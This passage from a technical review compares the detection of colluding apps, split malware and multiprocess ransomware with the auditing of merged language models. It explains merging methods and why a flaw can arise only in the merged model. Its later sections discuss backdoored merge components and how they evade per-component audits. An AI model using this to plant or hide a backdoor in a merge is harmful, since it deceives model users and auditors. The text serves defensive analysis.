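Covert channels such as the volume setting are even harder to detect, and Elish and colleagues call this an open problem. New software can also create channels that did not exist when researchers drew up their lists. Wu, Peng and colleagues found in *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) that AI agents that operate apps for a user can carry private data from one app to another, and that existing app scanners detected none of the malicious apps in their tests.

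The list of threats is also incomplete. Blasco and colleagues named sabotage as something colluding apps could do but wrote no rules for it. They had some reason to start from the threats that single apps pose, because an attacker can steal or damage the same things on a phone however many apps take part, and they knew of no evidence that collusion creates new threats. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might catch an attack that no rule describes, but they saw no way to test such software until someone discovers new examples of collusion.

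### Telling collusion from collaboration

Useful apps often exchange data. Amazon's shopping app, for instance, can pass a product to the Facebook app so that the user can post it. Asavoae, Blasco and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration*, explored whether machine learning could separate this kind of exchange from malicious collusion. They compared eight apps that contained MoPlus with apps from Amazon and Facebook, looking for features that a classifier could use.

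Most of the features they tried did not separate the two groups. Both groups included apps that checked which other apps were on the phone and apps with disguised code. The researchers expected colluding apps to have similar code, but the Amazon and Facebook apps were more alike than 24 of the 28 pairs of MoPlus apps. Perhaps this was because the measure compared the wording of the code rather than what the code did.

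The permissions that apps declare but never use looked more promising. For apps A and B, the researchers calculated

R = |used(A) ∪ used(B)| / |declared(A) ∪ declared(B)|

which is the share of the pair's declared permissions that its code uses. R ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 for the benign pairs and from 0.17 to 0.29 for the MoPlus pairs. Asavoae and colleagues took this as support for using R. However, the ranges overlap, there were only three benign pairs, and all three included the same Facebook app. The result also runs against their own expectation that malicious developers would request permissions they did not need, since the benign pairs left more of theirs unused.

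The app descriptions differed most clearly. Amazon's description told users that they could share products through Facebook, while the descriptions of the MoPlus apps did not mention any cooperation. Checking descriptions is sensible because two apps can behave identically and differ only in whether the user knows and approves of what they do, which no summary of the code can show. However, an attacker can write a misleading description.

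Asavoae and colleagues had only one known family of colluding apps to learn from, so they did not train a classifier, and they call their approach speculative. They suggest training software on harmless pairs alone and having it flag anything unusual. This would avoid the need for malicious examples, but false alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand would produce more than a million false alarms in a search of 1.26 billion pairs. A workable system would first have to use the summaries to discard pairs that cannot communicate, and then be very accurate on the rest.

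### When summaries are enough

Judging a pair of apps from two separate summaries works only if neither app changes when they share a phone. Installing the weather app does not alter the contacts app's code or permissions, so the contacts app's signature remains true when the weather app's facts are added to the database. Merging checkpoints, by contrast, changes the weights themselves. An update does change an app, but the store can summarise the new version. Code that an app downloads while running is a bigger problem, because the static analysis that produced the summary never examined it.

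The method also assumes that somebody can list every channel through which apps interact. The search skips pairs of apps with no path between them, which is safe if the list is complete and the signatures are accurate. If the list omits a channel, the search will skip pairs that can collude only through that channel.

Asavoae and colleagues argue that Android itself should make the list more reliable. They want every app to declare in its manifest all the ways it communicates with other apps and the internet addresses it may contact. Users and analysts could then see the connections without reconstructing them from code, and Android could enforce rules about them. Declarations would not stop two apps from signalling through the volume setting, because Android does not treat the use of that setting as communication.

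## Linking the pieces and inspecting the assembled program

Searching app summaries works fairly well on Android because apps must declare their permissions. Programs on an ordinary computer declare much less, so a defender can look for signs that several files began as one program, or watch the running system, where the parts eventually have to act together.

### Pieces that resemble one another

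Harter and Rowe tested whether statistics alone could detect signs of a common origin in the parts of a divided program, without a signature or any knowledge of what the program did.

Their method counts byte pairs. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 65,536 possible pairs, and a file's histogram is the list of how often each one occurs in it. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, x and y:

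cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching counts. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The result is 1 if the two files contain byte pairs in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no pair in common.

Suppose there were only three byte pairs. Two pieces of a split program have the counts P = (3, 4, 0) and Q = (4, 3, 0), and a harmless program has R = (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of P and Q is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, compared with 12/25 = 0.48 for P and R and 9/25 = 0.36 for Q and R. Doubling all the counts in a file would not change these similarities, so a long file can match a short one.

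The HDBSCAN algorithm then sorts the files into clusters of similar ones. Harter and Rowe ran the test 1,000 times with malware cut into five pieces and 1,000 times with fifteen. In each run, they took one malware sample from a collection of 1,235, cut up its code, mixed the pieces with 200 whole, harmless programs, and scored the cluster that contained the most pieces. They measured recall, the share of all the pieces that were in that cluster, and precision, the share of the cluster's files that were pieces.

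| Pieces | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

With the malware split into five pieces, the best cluster contained an average of 2.6 pieces and roughly one harmless program. The accuracy figures mean little, because a detector that called every file harmless would have classified 200 of the 205 files correctly, or 97.6 per cent.

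Recall falls as the pieces shrink because a short piece is a small sample of the code. The average malware file had about 113,000 byte pairs, so a piece one-fifteenth that size has about 7,500. Most of the 65,536 possible byte pairs then have a count of zero, and chance has a large effect on the other counts. Suppose a program uses two byte pairs equally often. Two long pieces of it might have counts of (50, 50) and (48, 52), a similarity of 0.999, while two short pieces might have (3, 1) and (1, 3), a similarity of only 0.6.

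The scoring may also account for some of the difference. A cluster containing a single piece has a recall of 0.2 when there are five pieces, but only 0.07 when there are fifteen. The precision expected by chance was higher in the fifteen-piece runs, because pieces made up 7 per cent of the files instead of 2.4 per cent.

Unlike Harter and Rowe, a defender would not know which cluster contained the most pieces. Harmless programs from one software company also resemble each other, so a cluster is only a reason to look more closely. Clustering would probably miss the contacts app and the weather app if different people had written them with different tools.

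### Searching memory

If one process gathers the parts, a memory scanner can find the whole program only if it takes a snapshot while all of it is in memory. If the parts run as separate processes, no process contains the whole program, and the defender again has to link them.

Harter and Rowe tried this with their simulated keylogger. They copied the executable memory of 120 harmless processes and of two versions of the keylogger, one with six processes and one with twenty. They then clustered the copies by the same measure. The keylogger's processes showed some similarity, but less than the pieces in the file experiment. For the six-process version, precision was perfect in three of the four set-ups, meaning no harmless process ended up in the keylogger's cluster.

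Memory is messier than a file. Its unused areas may contain zeros or data left by other processes, and its contents can change while a tool is copying them. Harter and Rowe tried discarding 16-byte chunks with very low or very high entropy, a measure of how varied data is, but this helped only with the twenty-process version. Their tool did not correct for changes during copying. They tested only one program, which they had written themselves, so the experiment shows that linking live processes is possible, but not how often it would work.

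### Judging what the parts do together

*Multiprocess Malware* (Ramilli, Bishop and Sun, 2011) and later papers show that malware can divide its work among several processes to defeat detectors that judge each process separately. Defenders have responded by judging the processes as a group.

Dalla Preda and Di Giusto (2011), in *Hunting distributed malware with the κ-calculus*, give a formal version of this idea. They borrow a notation from computational biology in which a system is a graph of connected nodes, and rules describe how the graph can change. K-ary code then consists of k programs with the rule sets R₁, …, Rₖ, each inside an ordinary host program. Two conditions matter most for detection:

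- Each host program, running by its own rules, still behaves as it did before the infection.
- The combined rules R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ damage the environment in which the programs run.

The first condition explains why checking the hosts separately can fail, and the second means that the harm comes from the combination. Researchers can use the model to simulate how a known attack spreads and to compare defences. It can't serve as a detector because somebody must first write down the rules. Dalla Preda and Di Giusto say it is unclear whether real malware fits the restricted setting in which Jacob and colleagues proved that detection is decidable.

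Judging processes as a group is practical for ransomware, because any program that encrypts a user's files has to change those files, however many processes share the work. *Minerva* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps a record for each file instead of each process. Each record has seven features, including how much of the file has changed, how many processes have used it and how random the newly written data looks. Neural networks classify each record over periods from a quarter of a second to four seconds. If they classify two consecutive periods as malicious, Minerva flags every process that used the file during them.

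In tests, Minerva detected 99.98 per cent of the files that multiprocess ransomware had attacked. It also wrongly flagged 2.75 per cent of the files with only harmless activity. The multiprocess samples came from a research prototype, and Minerva had been trained on other data from the same source, so the detection rate may be lower for attacks by other people. Hitaj and colleagues also built variants meant to evade Minerva, and it still detected at least 98 per cent of the affected files on average for each type.

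Finding the attack is easier than finding all its parts. LaPointe (2021), in *Detecting Evasive Multiprocess Ransomware*, built two classifiers that detected the presence of such ransomware with over 99 per cent recall and perfect precision. Only one could also identify the processes involved, and its precision reached 92.4 per cent only after the ransomware had encrypted hundreds of files. Minerva has a similar difficulty, because it gives a harmless process that used an attacked file the same verdict as the ransomware.

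### What a provenance graph stores

Theft can leave the user's files unchanged, so defenders need a record of more than file changes to detect it. A provenance graph records which process did what to which file, process or network connection. *APT-MCL* (2026) defines the graph as a set of nodes V and a set of edges E. Each edge (u, v, a) means that u performed action a on v, such as a text editor writing to a document.

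*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that builds this graph from logs that Windows, Linux and FreeBSD can already produce. For each process, the system stores the identification number, the command that started it and the owner. For each file or connection, it stores the name, type and owner. It also records the time of each event. It can store 38 million events in 329 megabytes of memory.

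Each item in the graph also has tags for how far the system trusts its source and how confidential its data is. When information flows from one item to another, the tags go with it. By default, an output gets the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality of any of its inputs. Suppose the contacts app and the weather app were desktop programs from an unfamiliar website, on a computer whose administrator had tagged the address book as sensitive:

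1. A browser downloads both programs. The website has the trust tag "unknown", so the saved files get it too.
2. The user starts the programs, and the tag passes to the two processes. SLEUTH raises an alarm for running untrusted code, as it would for many harmless downloads.
3. The contacts program reads the address book, and its process becomes "sensitive".
4. It writes to a settings file, which becomes both "unknown" and "sensitive".
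5. The weather program reads the settings file, and its process becomes "sensitive" as well.
6. The weather program sends data over the internet. SLEUTH raises an alarm because code of unknown origin is sending sensitive data out.

Reading a settings file and sending data are both ordinary. The last step is suspicious only because of the earlier steps, and the tags carry a record of those steps forward.

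The tags describe whole processes and files, not individual pieces of data, so SLEUTH would raise the same alarm if the contacts program read the address book and then saved only a colour scheme. Taint analysis of the code, as in DIALDroid, could tell the two cases apart. SLEUTH could also miss a real theft if both programs came from a source it trusted, as an official app store might be, because neither rule would apply.

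After an alarm, SLEUTH searches the graph backwards for the point of entry. It looks for the path with the lowest total weight, giving steps between trusted items a high weight and steps between untrusted items a low one. It then searches forwards for everything the attack may have affected. Hossain and colleagues tested it in an exercise run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which a red team played the attackers and more than 99.9 per cent of events were harmless. SLEUTH reduced one log of 38.5 million events to a graph of 130 events.

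The parts of an attack may act days or weeks apart. *HOLMES* (2018) therefore links alarms by whether information flowed between the events that triggered them, rather than by timing. This suits sequential malware, whose parts may never run at the same time.

Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker arrived after monitoring began and cannot alter the logs. If either assumption fails, the graph may lack the event that connects the parts.

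### Error rates in real use

Most recent systems learn what normal activity looks like in a provenance graph and flag departures from it, rather than relying on hand-written rules. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, using data from customers of two commercial security services. They report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.61 for an attack that used other people's servers to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 for a long-running theft of information.

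The best detector, NodLink, had an AUC above 0.9 in both cases, much better than the average, but it still raised far too many false alarms. On one server in the mining attack, it found 86 per cent of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. In the theft, it found 95 per cent of the malicious processes, with about 135 false alarms for every correct one. Another detector, Orthrus, raised only nine false alarms in the mining attack, but it found only nine of 31,729 malicious items.

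Three of the five detectors also had false positive rates above 23 per cent on a computer that was not under attack but whose activity changed from day to day. Grouping similar alarms cut NodLink's rate on that computer from about 25 per cent to about 10 per cent. In the mining attack, NodLink's tens of thousands of false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs, many of which had run repeatedly.

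*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) points out that a system with 99.99 per cent accuracy may still raise an impractical number of false alarms. In a graph with ten million items, that accuracy would mean 1,000 mistakes.

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared four learned detectors with a simple method that flagged any process not on a list of program names and locations seen during training. The simple method had the highest F-measure at the chosen alarm thresholds on all four main datasets, which came from a DARPA exercise. Theseus, a detector the researchers built, came close on the dataset with the most complete records, scoring 0.25 against 0.27. A lower threshold raised Theseus's score to 0.62, but the researchers found that threshold by trying several on the test data.

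The list ignores every connection between processes, so these benchmarks are weak evidence that learned detectors benefit from the connections in the graph. A defender needs those connections to catch split malware whose parts look normal. The list would also miss any attack that used only familiar programs.

Guerra and colleagues distinguish raising an alarm about an attack from finding the processes that carried it out. On one dataset, 88 per cent of the processes flagged by the detector Velox were malicious, but it found less than 1 per cent of the attack's processes. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation. With split malware, however, the analyst must still find the other parts, and may dismiss the alarm as a false positive.

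Some published scores also make detectors look more accurate than they are. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) re-examined 994 alarms from the detector ThreaTrace. Only seven were for items on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious items, a precision of 0.007. ThreaTrace's scoring method gives a precision of 0.938 for the same alarms, because it gives credit for malicious items within two graph steps of an alarm and ignores false alarms within two steps of a malicious item. A harmless program that had read the same file as the malware would therefore not count as a false alarm. Moon and colleagues also found that the test's answers had been used to choose a model or set a threshold for four of nine published detectors.

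### Traces of origin or access to the whole

Clustering works only if the pieces share traces of their origin. Analysts can use it on stored files before any of them run, without a list of channels or threats. It should work well on copies of a single library, such as MoPlus, and badly on small pieces or on parts written by different authors.

Monitoring the assembled program does not require the pieces to resemble one another, but it does require access to the running computer, often with administrator rights, and logs that cover every relevant event. Detection also has to wait until the parts have begun to act. Hitaj and colleagues estimate that fast ransomware would encrypt 19 files on average in the half second that Minerva needs to detect it. Running the program in a sandbox avoids that loss, but the analyst must first collect all the parts and get them to run together.

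Analysts could use the two approaches together. A provenance graph can show whether the members of a cluster have exchanged anything, which would clear many groups of harmless programs from the same company. Once one process has triggered an alarm, code similarity could help an analyst find related parts that have not yet acted.

Both become harder to use when the parts are on different computers. SLEUTH builds a separate graph for each computer, so a defender would have to join the graphs to follow an attack from one computer to another.

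## How merging combines models and how this differs from assembling code

Merging software produces a single new set of weights, calculating each one from the corresponding weights of the original models. The merged model doesn't contain the originals as separate parts, whereas installing one app beside another leaves both unchanged.

### One formula, four methods

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of its base, so it lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Ma and colleagues write the most common merging methods as a single formula:

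θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁f(τ₁) + … + λₙf(τₙ)

Here θ stands for a full set of weights, and τ₁ to τₙ are the task vectors of the n components. Each coefficient λ sets how much its component contributes, and f is a processing step that depends on the method.

Averaging takes the mean of the components' weights. This fits the formula if f does nothing and every coefficient is 1/n.

Task arithmetic also leaves the task vectors as they are, but the person merging the models chooses the coefficients, usually by trying several values on a validation set. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding a single task vector to the base model with a coefficient of 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative coefficient moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language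 model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

TIES tries to stop the components from interfering with one another. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, by default the top 20 per cent, and setting the rest to zero.
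2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total decides whether the merged weight will go up or down.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

Yadav and colleagues found that some parameter changes go in opposite directions even when only two models are merged, and that these conflicts become more common as more models are added.

DARE drops changes at random instead of by size. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each change's expected contribution to a layer's output the same. Another method, such as task arithmetic, then adds up the thinned task vectors. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) could drop 90 per cent of the changes, and sometimes 99 per cent, with little loss of performance. This worked because ordinary fine-tuning had usually moved each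 weight by less than 0.002. After extensive further training on new text, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked.

### A worked example with four weights

Suppose a model has four weights, all equal to 10 in the base model. Component A has the task vector (6, 1, −4, 0) and component B has (2, 1, 8, −1). To suit such a small model, TIES keeps the largest half of each vector and DARE drops half.

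| Method | Combined change | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (4, 1, 2, −0.5) | (14, 11, 12, 9.5) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (8, 2, 4, −1) | (18, 12, 14, 9) |
| TIES, λ = 1 | (4, 0, 8, 0) | (14, 10, 18, 10) |
| DARE, then task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (12, 2, 8, 0) | (22, 12, 18, 10) |

TIES trims component A to (6, 0, −4, 0) and component B to (2, 0, 8, 0). Both raise the first weight, so TIES takes the mean, 4. Their changes to the third weight have opposite signs and a positive sum, so TIES uses B's 8 and ignores A's −4.

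The DARE row shows one random draw, which dropped A's second and fourth changes and B's first and fourth. Doubling the remaining changes gives (12, 0, −8, 0) for A and (0, 2, 16, 0) for B. Over many draws, the merged result would average (8, 2, 4, −1), the same as for task arithmetic. With only four weights, a single draw can be far from this average, but each output of a real layer sums thousands of weighted inputs, so the random errors largely cancel.

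Fine-tuning lowered A's third weight from 10 to 6, but all four merged models have a third weight above 10, so merging can reverse part of what a component learned.

With fixed settings, TIES performed better than averaging and task arithmetic on three of the four models that Yadav and colleagues fully fine-tuned. On one of the three, the image model ViT-B/32, the merged version still scored lower than separate fine-tuned models, at 72.4 per cent compared with 90.5 per cent.

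### Why behaviour does not add up

In task arithmetic the changes to the weights add up exactly, but the resulting changes in behaviour usually do not, because a model's behaviour is rarely a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and a score s(x, y) = xy. The base is (0, 0) and the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The base and each component alone score 0, but the sum of the components, (1, 1), scores 1, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.25. The example does not model any harmful behaviour, but it shows that a quantity can be zero in the base and in both components and still be nonzero in the merged model.

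Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, separate this effect from the rest. If u and v are the changes that merging adds to the base θ, then

s(θ + u + v) − s(θ) = [s(θ + u) − s(θ)] + [s(θ + v) − s(θ)] + I(u, v)

The two brackets are the effects of u and v separately, and I(u, v) is the interaction, or whatever is left over. For small changes and a smooth score, it is approximately

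I(u, v) ≈ uᵀHv

where H, the Hessian matrix, records for every pair of weights how much changing one alters the effect of changing the other. In the example, the entry for x and y is 1, so the interaction is 1. The formula is exact here because xy has no higher-order terms. If u = λ₁τ₁ and v = λ₂τ₂, the interaction is about λ₁λ₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂. Averaging two models halves both coefficients, which is why the score falls to a quarter.

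Tests of the components cannot reveal the interaction, because its definition includes the score of the merged model.

Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, or nearly at right angles, and suggested that this is why adding them works so well. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) are exactly orthogonal and still interact. Ji and colleagues also give an example in which orthogonal vectors do not interact and the merge still fails. In their example, the score on task A is x − 2y and the score on task B is y − 2x. For any positive ε, a specialist at (ε, 0) gains ε on task A, and one at (0, ε) gains ε on task B. Their sum, (ε, ε), scores −ε on both tasks, below the base model's score of 0.

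An auditor could have predicted this second failure by testing both specialists on both tasks. The tests would show that the first specialist loses 2ε on task B, and the auditor could calculate the merged scores exactly from the results. It therefore makes sense to test a mathematics model for behaviour unrelated to mathematics. When the score is xy, no test of the components would help an auditor predict the failure.

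In principle, it is possible to guarantee that the merged model improves. Suppose the strength of H never exceeds K in the region between the base and the merged model. The interaction is then at most K times the product of the lengths of u and v. If the separate effects add up to an improvement larger than this, the merged model must improve too. Ji and colleagues did not establish such a limit for the language models they tested, and they warn that testing pairs is not enough for larger merges.

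### How far real models depart from simple addition

Merging is useful only because interactions are sometimes small. When Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of two image-classification tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the specialist models' accuracy. With all eight tasks, the best merge kept 91.2 per cent.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify the condition that makes this possible, which they call weight disentanglement. The merged model must behave as if only one task's vector had been added when the input is from that task, and like the base model when the input is from none of the tasks. An image model they examined came close to this for small coefficients, but its errors grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. Models with random weights lacked the property, so it appears to come from pre-training.

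Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has separate inputs. Refusal fits this assumption badly, because a harmful request can also be a request for code. The task vectors from coding and safety training would then both affect the reply.

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured the interaction in language models. They trained adapters for different tasks and combined them in pairs over a grid of coefficients. For each prompt, they predicted the merged model's first token (a word or part of a word) by adding the two adapters' separate effects on the model's scores for each possible token. They then divided the error of this prediction by the total distance that merging had moved the model from its base.

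On coding prompts, the ratio in a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about 2.5 per cent for adapters trained on code and mathematics, and 8.5 per cent for those trained on code and safety. Combining the code vector with a random vector of the same length gave at most 0.5 per cent. On mathematics prompts, the two pairs of adapters differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The highest ratio in a later set of pairs was 39 per cent, for safety and translation on summarisation prompts. So interactions are often small, but their size depends on both the components and the input.

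The difference between the pairs also depended on the prompt template. On a set of public coding prompts, it was 6.9 percentage points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts in the template used to train the adapters, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template the adapters had never seen. Simple summaries of the weights, such as the angle between the task vectors, did not predict which pairs would interact. The measure covers only the first token, so it does not show how a full reply would change.

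Ji and colleagues tested whether merging two models, each chosen for a different task, improved performance on both tasks. The models were random variations of a base model rather than fine-tuned versions, and for each task the researchers picked the best of 5,000. Averaging the two selected models improved both tasks in only 27 per cent of 525 trials on five base models. A more careful procedure raised this to 53 per cent by screening the components, trying up to 50 merges and rejecting any that failed a validation test. Even so, in 17 per cent of trials the accepted merge did worse than the base model on new examples of at least one task.

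### Two ways to merge LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter's update to a weight matrix is a product, BA. Someone who wants to average two adapters can average the products, which gives

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

or average the factors separately and then multiply, which gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The second result contains two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, each of which multiplies one adapter's B matrix by the other's A matrix. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 4 and A₂ = 1. The two updates are 6 and 4, and their average is 5. Averaging the factors first and then multiplying them gives 3 × 2 = 6.

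*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they do not correspond to an adapter that anyone could have trained. They arise in federated learning, in which many devices train adapters on their own data and a server combines them. According to *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), the server does not average the products because the devices train the factors, and it cannot split an averaged product back into factors for the next round.

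With this method, the adapters' weight updates are not simply added together, so the merged model can depart from simple addition even before the adapters' effects on its behaviour interact. A record of a merge should therefore state how the software combined the adapters, as well as which adapters and coefficients it used.

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA updates for different tasks vary more in magnitude than full fine-tuning updates do, and that larger ones tend to dominate the merge. On eight image tasks, adapters merged by task arithmetic averaged 74 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the separate adapters.

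### No assembler runs and no message passes

Split malware has an assembler or coordinator and a channel that a defender can watch, but a merged model in use has neither. A script reads the checkpoints, does the arithmetic and saves a new file, after which the components are no longer needed. The script may be an ordinary tool such as MergeKit, which does the same calculation whether the components are safe or not. A provenance graph of the computer would show which files went into the merge, but nothing in the process would look suspicious.

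A merged model exists as a complete file before anyone uses it. Testers can therefore take as long as they need to examine it, whereas they have to catch centralised malware in memory at the right moment. On balance, this difference helps the defender, provided that somebody tests the file.

It helps less if software combines adapters while the model is running, as Zhu and colleagues did in some of their experiments. A service that worked this way would not need to save a merged checkpoint, so an auditor would have to recreate the combination to test it.

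### Nobody can read the components back

A signature can still match one part of an assembled program because that part's bytes are still there. Merging changes almost every weight, so a hash of a checkpoint known to be dangerous will not match a model merged from it. The components' changes also can't be worked out from the merged weights alone. If averaging two components changed a weight by 4, their own changes might have been 6 and 2, 9 and −1, or any other pair that adds up to 8.

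If models were merged by averaging or task arithmetic, someone who has the merged model, the base, the coefficients and all the components but one can recover the missing one. In the example, doubling the averaged change (4, 1, 2, −0.5) and subtracting A's task vector gives B's, (2, 1, 8, −1). This does not work for TIES or DARE, which discard some of the changes. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites a proof that merged weights retain information about the tasks, but that information does not necessarily make it possible to recover the original components.

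The alteration also means that an audit of a component does not apply to the merged model. Averaging moves component A in the example from (16, 11, 6, 10) to (14, 11, 12, 9.5), a displacement of (−2, 0, 6, −0.5). *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies the effect of such displacements by expanding each component's loss, a measure of its errors, around its fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning ends near a minimum, so a displacement d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is now the Hessian at that minimum. The increase is small in directions where the loss is flat and large where it is steeply curved. If a component's refusals depend on a steeply curved direction, merging can damage them.

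This difference mostly hinders the defender, who cannot search a merged model for known parts or rely on the parts' test results. It also hinders an attacker, whose component has to keep working after changes that would break most programs.

### Coefficients can take any value

A set of malware parts has a finite number of combinations, because each part is either present or absent. Merging just two task vectors allows infinitely many, because each vector's coefficient can take any value. Suppose a behaviour appeared only when the product of the two coefficients reached 0.5. It would be absent with both coefficients at 0.7, which gives 0.49, but present with both at 0.8, which gives 0.64. A safety test at one setting is therefore little evidence about another unless the tester knows how quickly the behaviour changes between them.

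Even a coarse search soon becomes large. Ma and colleagues made 120 merged models by using every combination of three base models, two added skills, four methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0.

This is a disadvantage for someone auditing a component in advance, but the person doing the merge benefits because the coefficients offer a gradual control that malware does not. In the second-order approximation, halving both coefficients cuts the interaction to a quarter but only halves the part of each component's own effect that is proportional to its coefficient. Merging with smaller coefficients may therefore keep much of the desired skill with less of the unexpected behavior.

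### An innocent person usually does the merging

Someone who writes split malware normally designs the parts, the channel and the assembly together. In research on attacks against merging, the attacker usually controls much less. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker contributes one model and knows nothing about the other models, the merging method or the coefficients. The person doing the merge controls the method and the coefficients but does not know whether any contribution contains a backdoor and cannot see how the contributors trained their models.

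When someone downloads models from a public hub and merges them, the defender has two advantages. The attacker has to cope with choices a stranger makes later, and that stranger has all the components and no wish to cause harm. The person merging could test every component and the result, whereas a malware analyst may have half of an attack and no idea where the other half is.

People who merge models may not think to do a safety audit, or may lack the time or skill for one. They may then publish the merged model under their own name, so users see a trusted source instead of the attacker.

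### Components normally share a base

Merging adds the models' corresponding weights, so the models must have the same architecture, and corresponding weights must do the same job. Programs are much easier to combine because they can exchange files even when different people wrote them in different languages.

Song and Zheng explain why this second condition usually fails for models trained separately. The units in a layer can appear in any order without changing what the network computes. Suppose one network calculates h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and outputs h₁ + 3h₂, while another calculates h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = x₁ and outputs 3h₁ + h₂. Both compute x₁ + 3x₂. Averaging their weights turns both hidden units into (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the output into 2x₁ + 2x₂, which neither network computes. Fine-tuning models from the same base keeps their units in the same order and their weights close together, in a region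 where averaging tends not to raise the loss much.

Only checkpoints from the same base are likely to end up in a merge, so a defender can search within those groups and subtract the base to see exactly what each contributor changed. The groups can still be large. Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned from one version of BERT, an older language model, which makes about 4.5 million pairs. Many uploaders also do not name the base they used.

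The need for a shared base helps the defender for now, but this restriction may weaken as methods improve. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters a task vector to suit a different base of the same architecture. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) constructs a new vector for a base whose layers may have a different width, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) combines tasks learned by several different models. These methods alter or rebuild the task vector, so a defender who has examined the original would have to examine the new one as well.

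### Nobody needs to intend the harm

Colluding apps usually have an author who planned the collusion, although a shared advertising library can leak data by accident. Accidents are a much larger part of the problem with merging. Every contributor may have trained a useful model in good faith, and the person merging the models may have wanted only to combine their skills. In the example from Ji and colleagues, both specialist models are good at their own tasks, but the merged model is worse than the base model at both.

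Some of the evidence that malware analysts use, such as disguised code, false app descriptions and suspicious accounts, will then be missing because nobody has anything to hide. Removing dishonest contributors from a hub would not prevent such failures.

Nobody designs an accidental flaw to escape detection, so an ordinary test is more likely to find one than to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. Defenders can also ask people who publish models in good faith for their training data or the exact version of their base model. A defender who cares mainly about accidents is therefore better off than one who faces a capable attacker, but has to check many more merges.

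### A task vector has no fixed meaning

The comparison with split malware is weakest on this point. The contacts app reads the address book whichever other apps are on the phone, so a summary of what it does stays true. No single summary works for a task vector, because its effect depends on the weights it is added to. In the example with the score xy, the first task vector adds 1 to x, which raises the score by 1 if y is 1, lowers it by 1 if y is −1, and leaves it unchanged if y is 0.

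The effect of adding a skill can also depend on the base model. Ma and colleagues found that adding a mathematics skill lowered the measured attack success rate of two base models and raised that of a third, although part of the apparent improvement came from how they scored replies.

The effect of code depends on its surroundings too. The compiler in the confused deputy story did no harm until a user gave it the name of the billing file. But its instructions stayed the same, and an analyst could list the files it had permission to write to and see the danger. Nobody has a comparable list for a task vector, whose effect can depend on billions of other weights.

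The analogy could still be good enough if each task vector had nearly the same effect after merging as it does alone, which is often true for small changes to a shared base model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors produces internal features close to the sum of the features each produces separately. A summary of each task vector might therefore predict the merged model's ordinary behaviour fairly well.

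Such a prediction is least reliable when a flaw emerges only in the merged model. If thorough tests find nothing wrong with the base or the components, the flaw must come largely from their interaction, the part of the combined effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* accepts that this part is small but attributes the interference between tasks to its direction rather than its size, so a defender cannot dismiss an interaction just because it is small.

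## What has been measured about the safety of merged models

In most of the unsafe merges that researchers have measured, one of the component models or the base model already had the flaw. The only clear cases in which the flaw first appeared in the merged model are ones that researchers produced on purpose.

### One misaligned component

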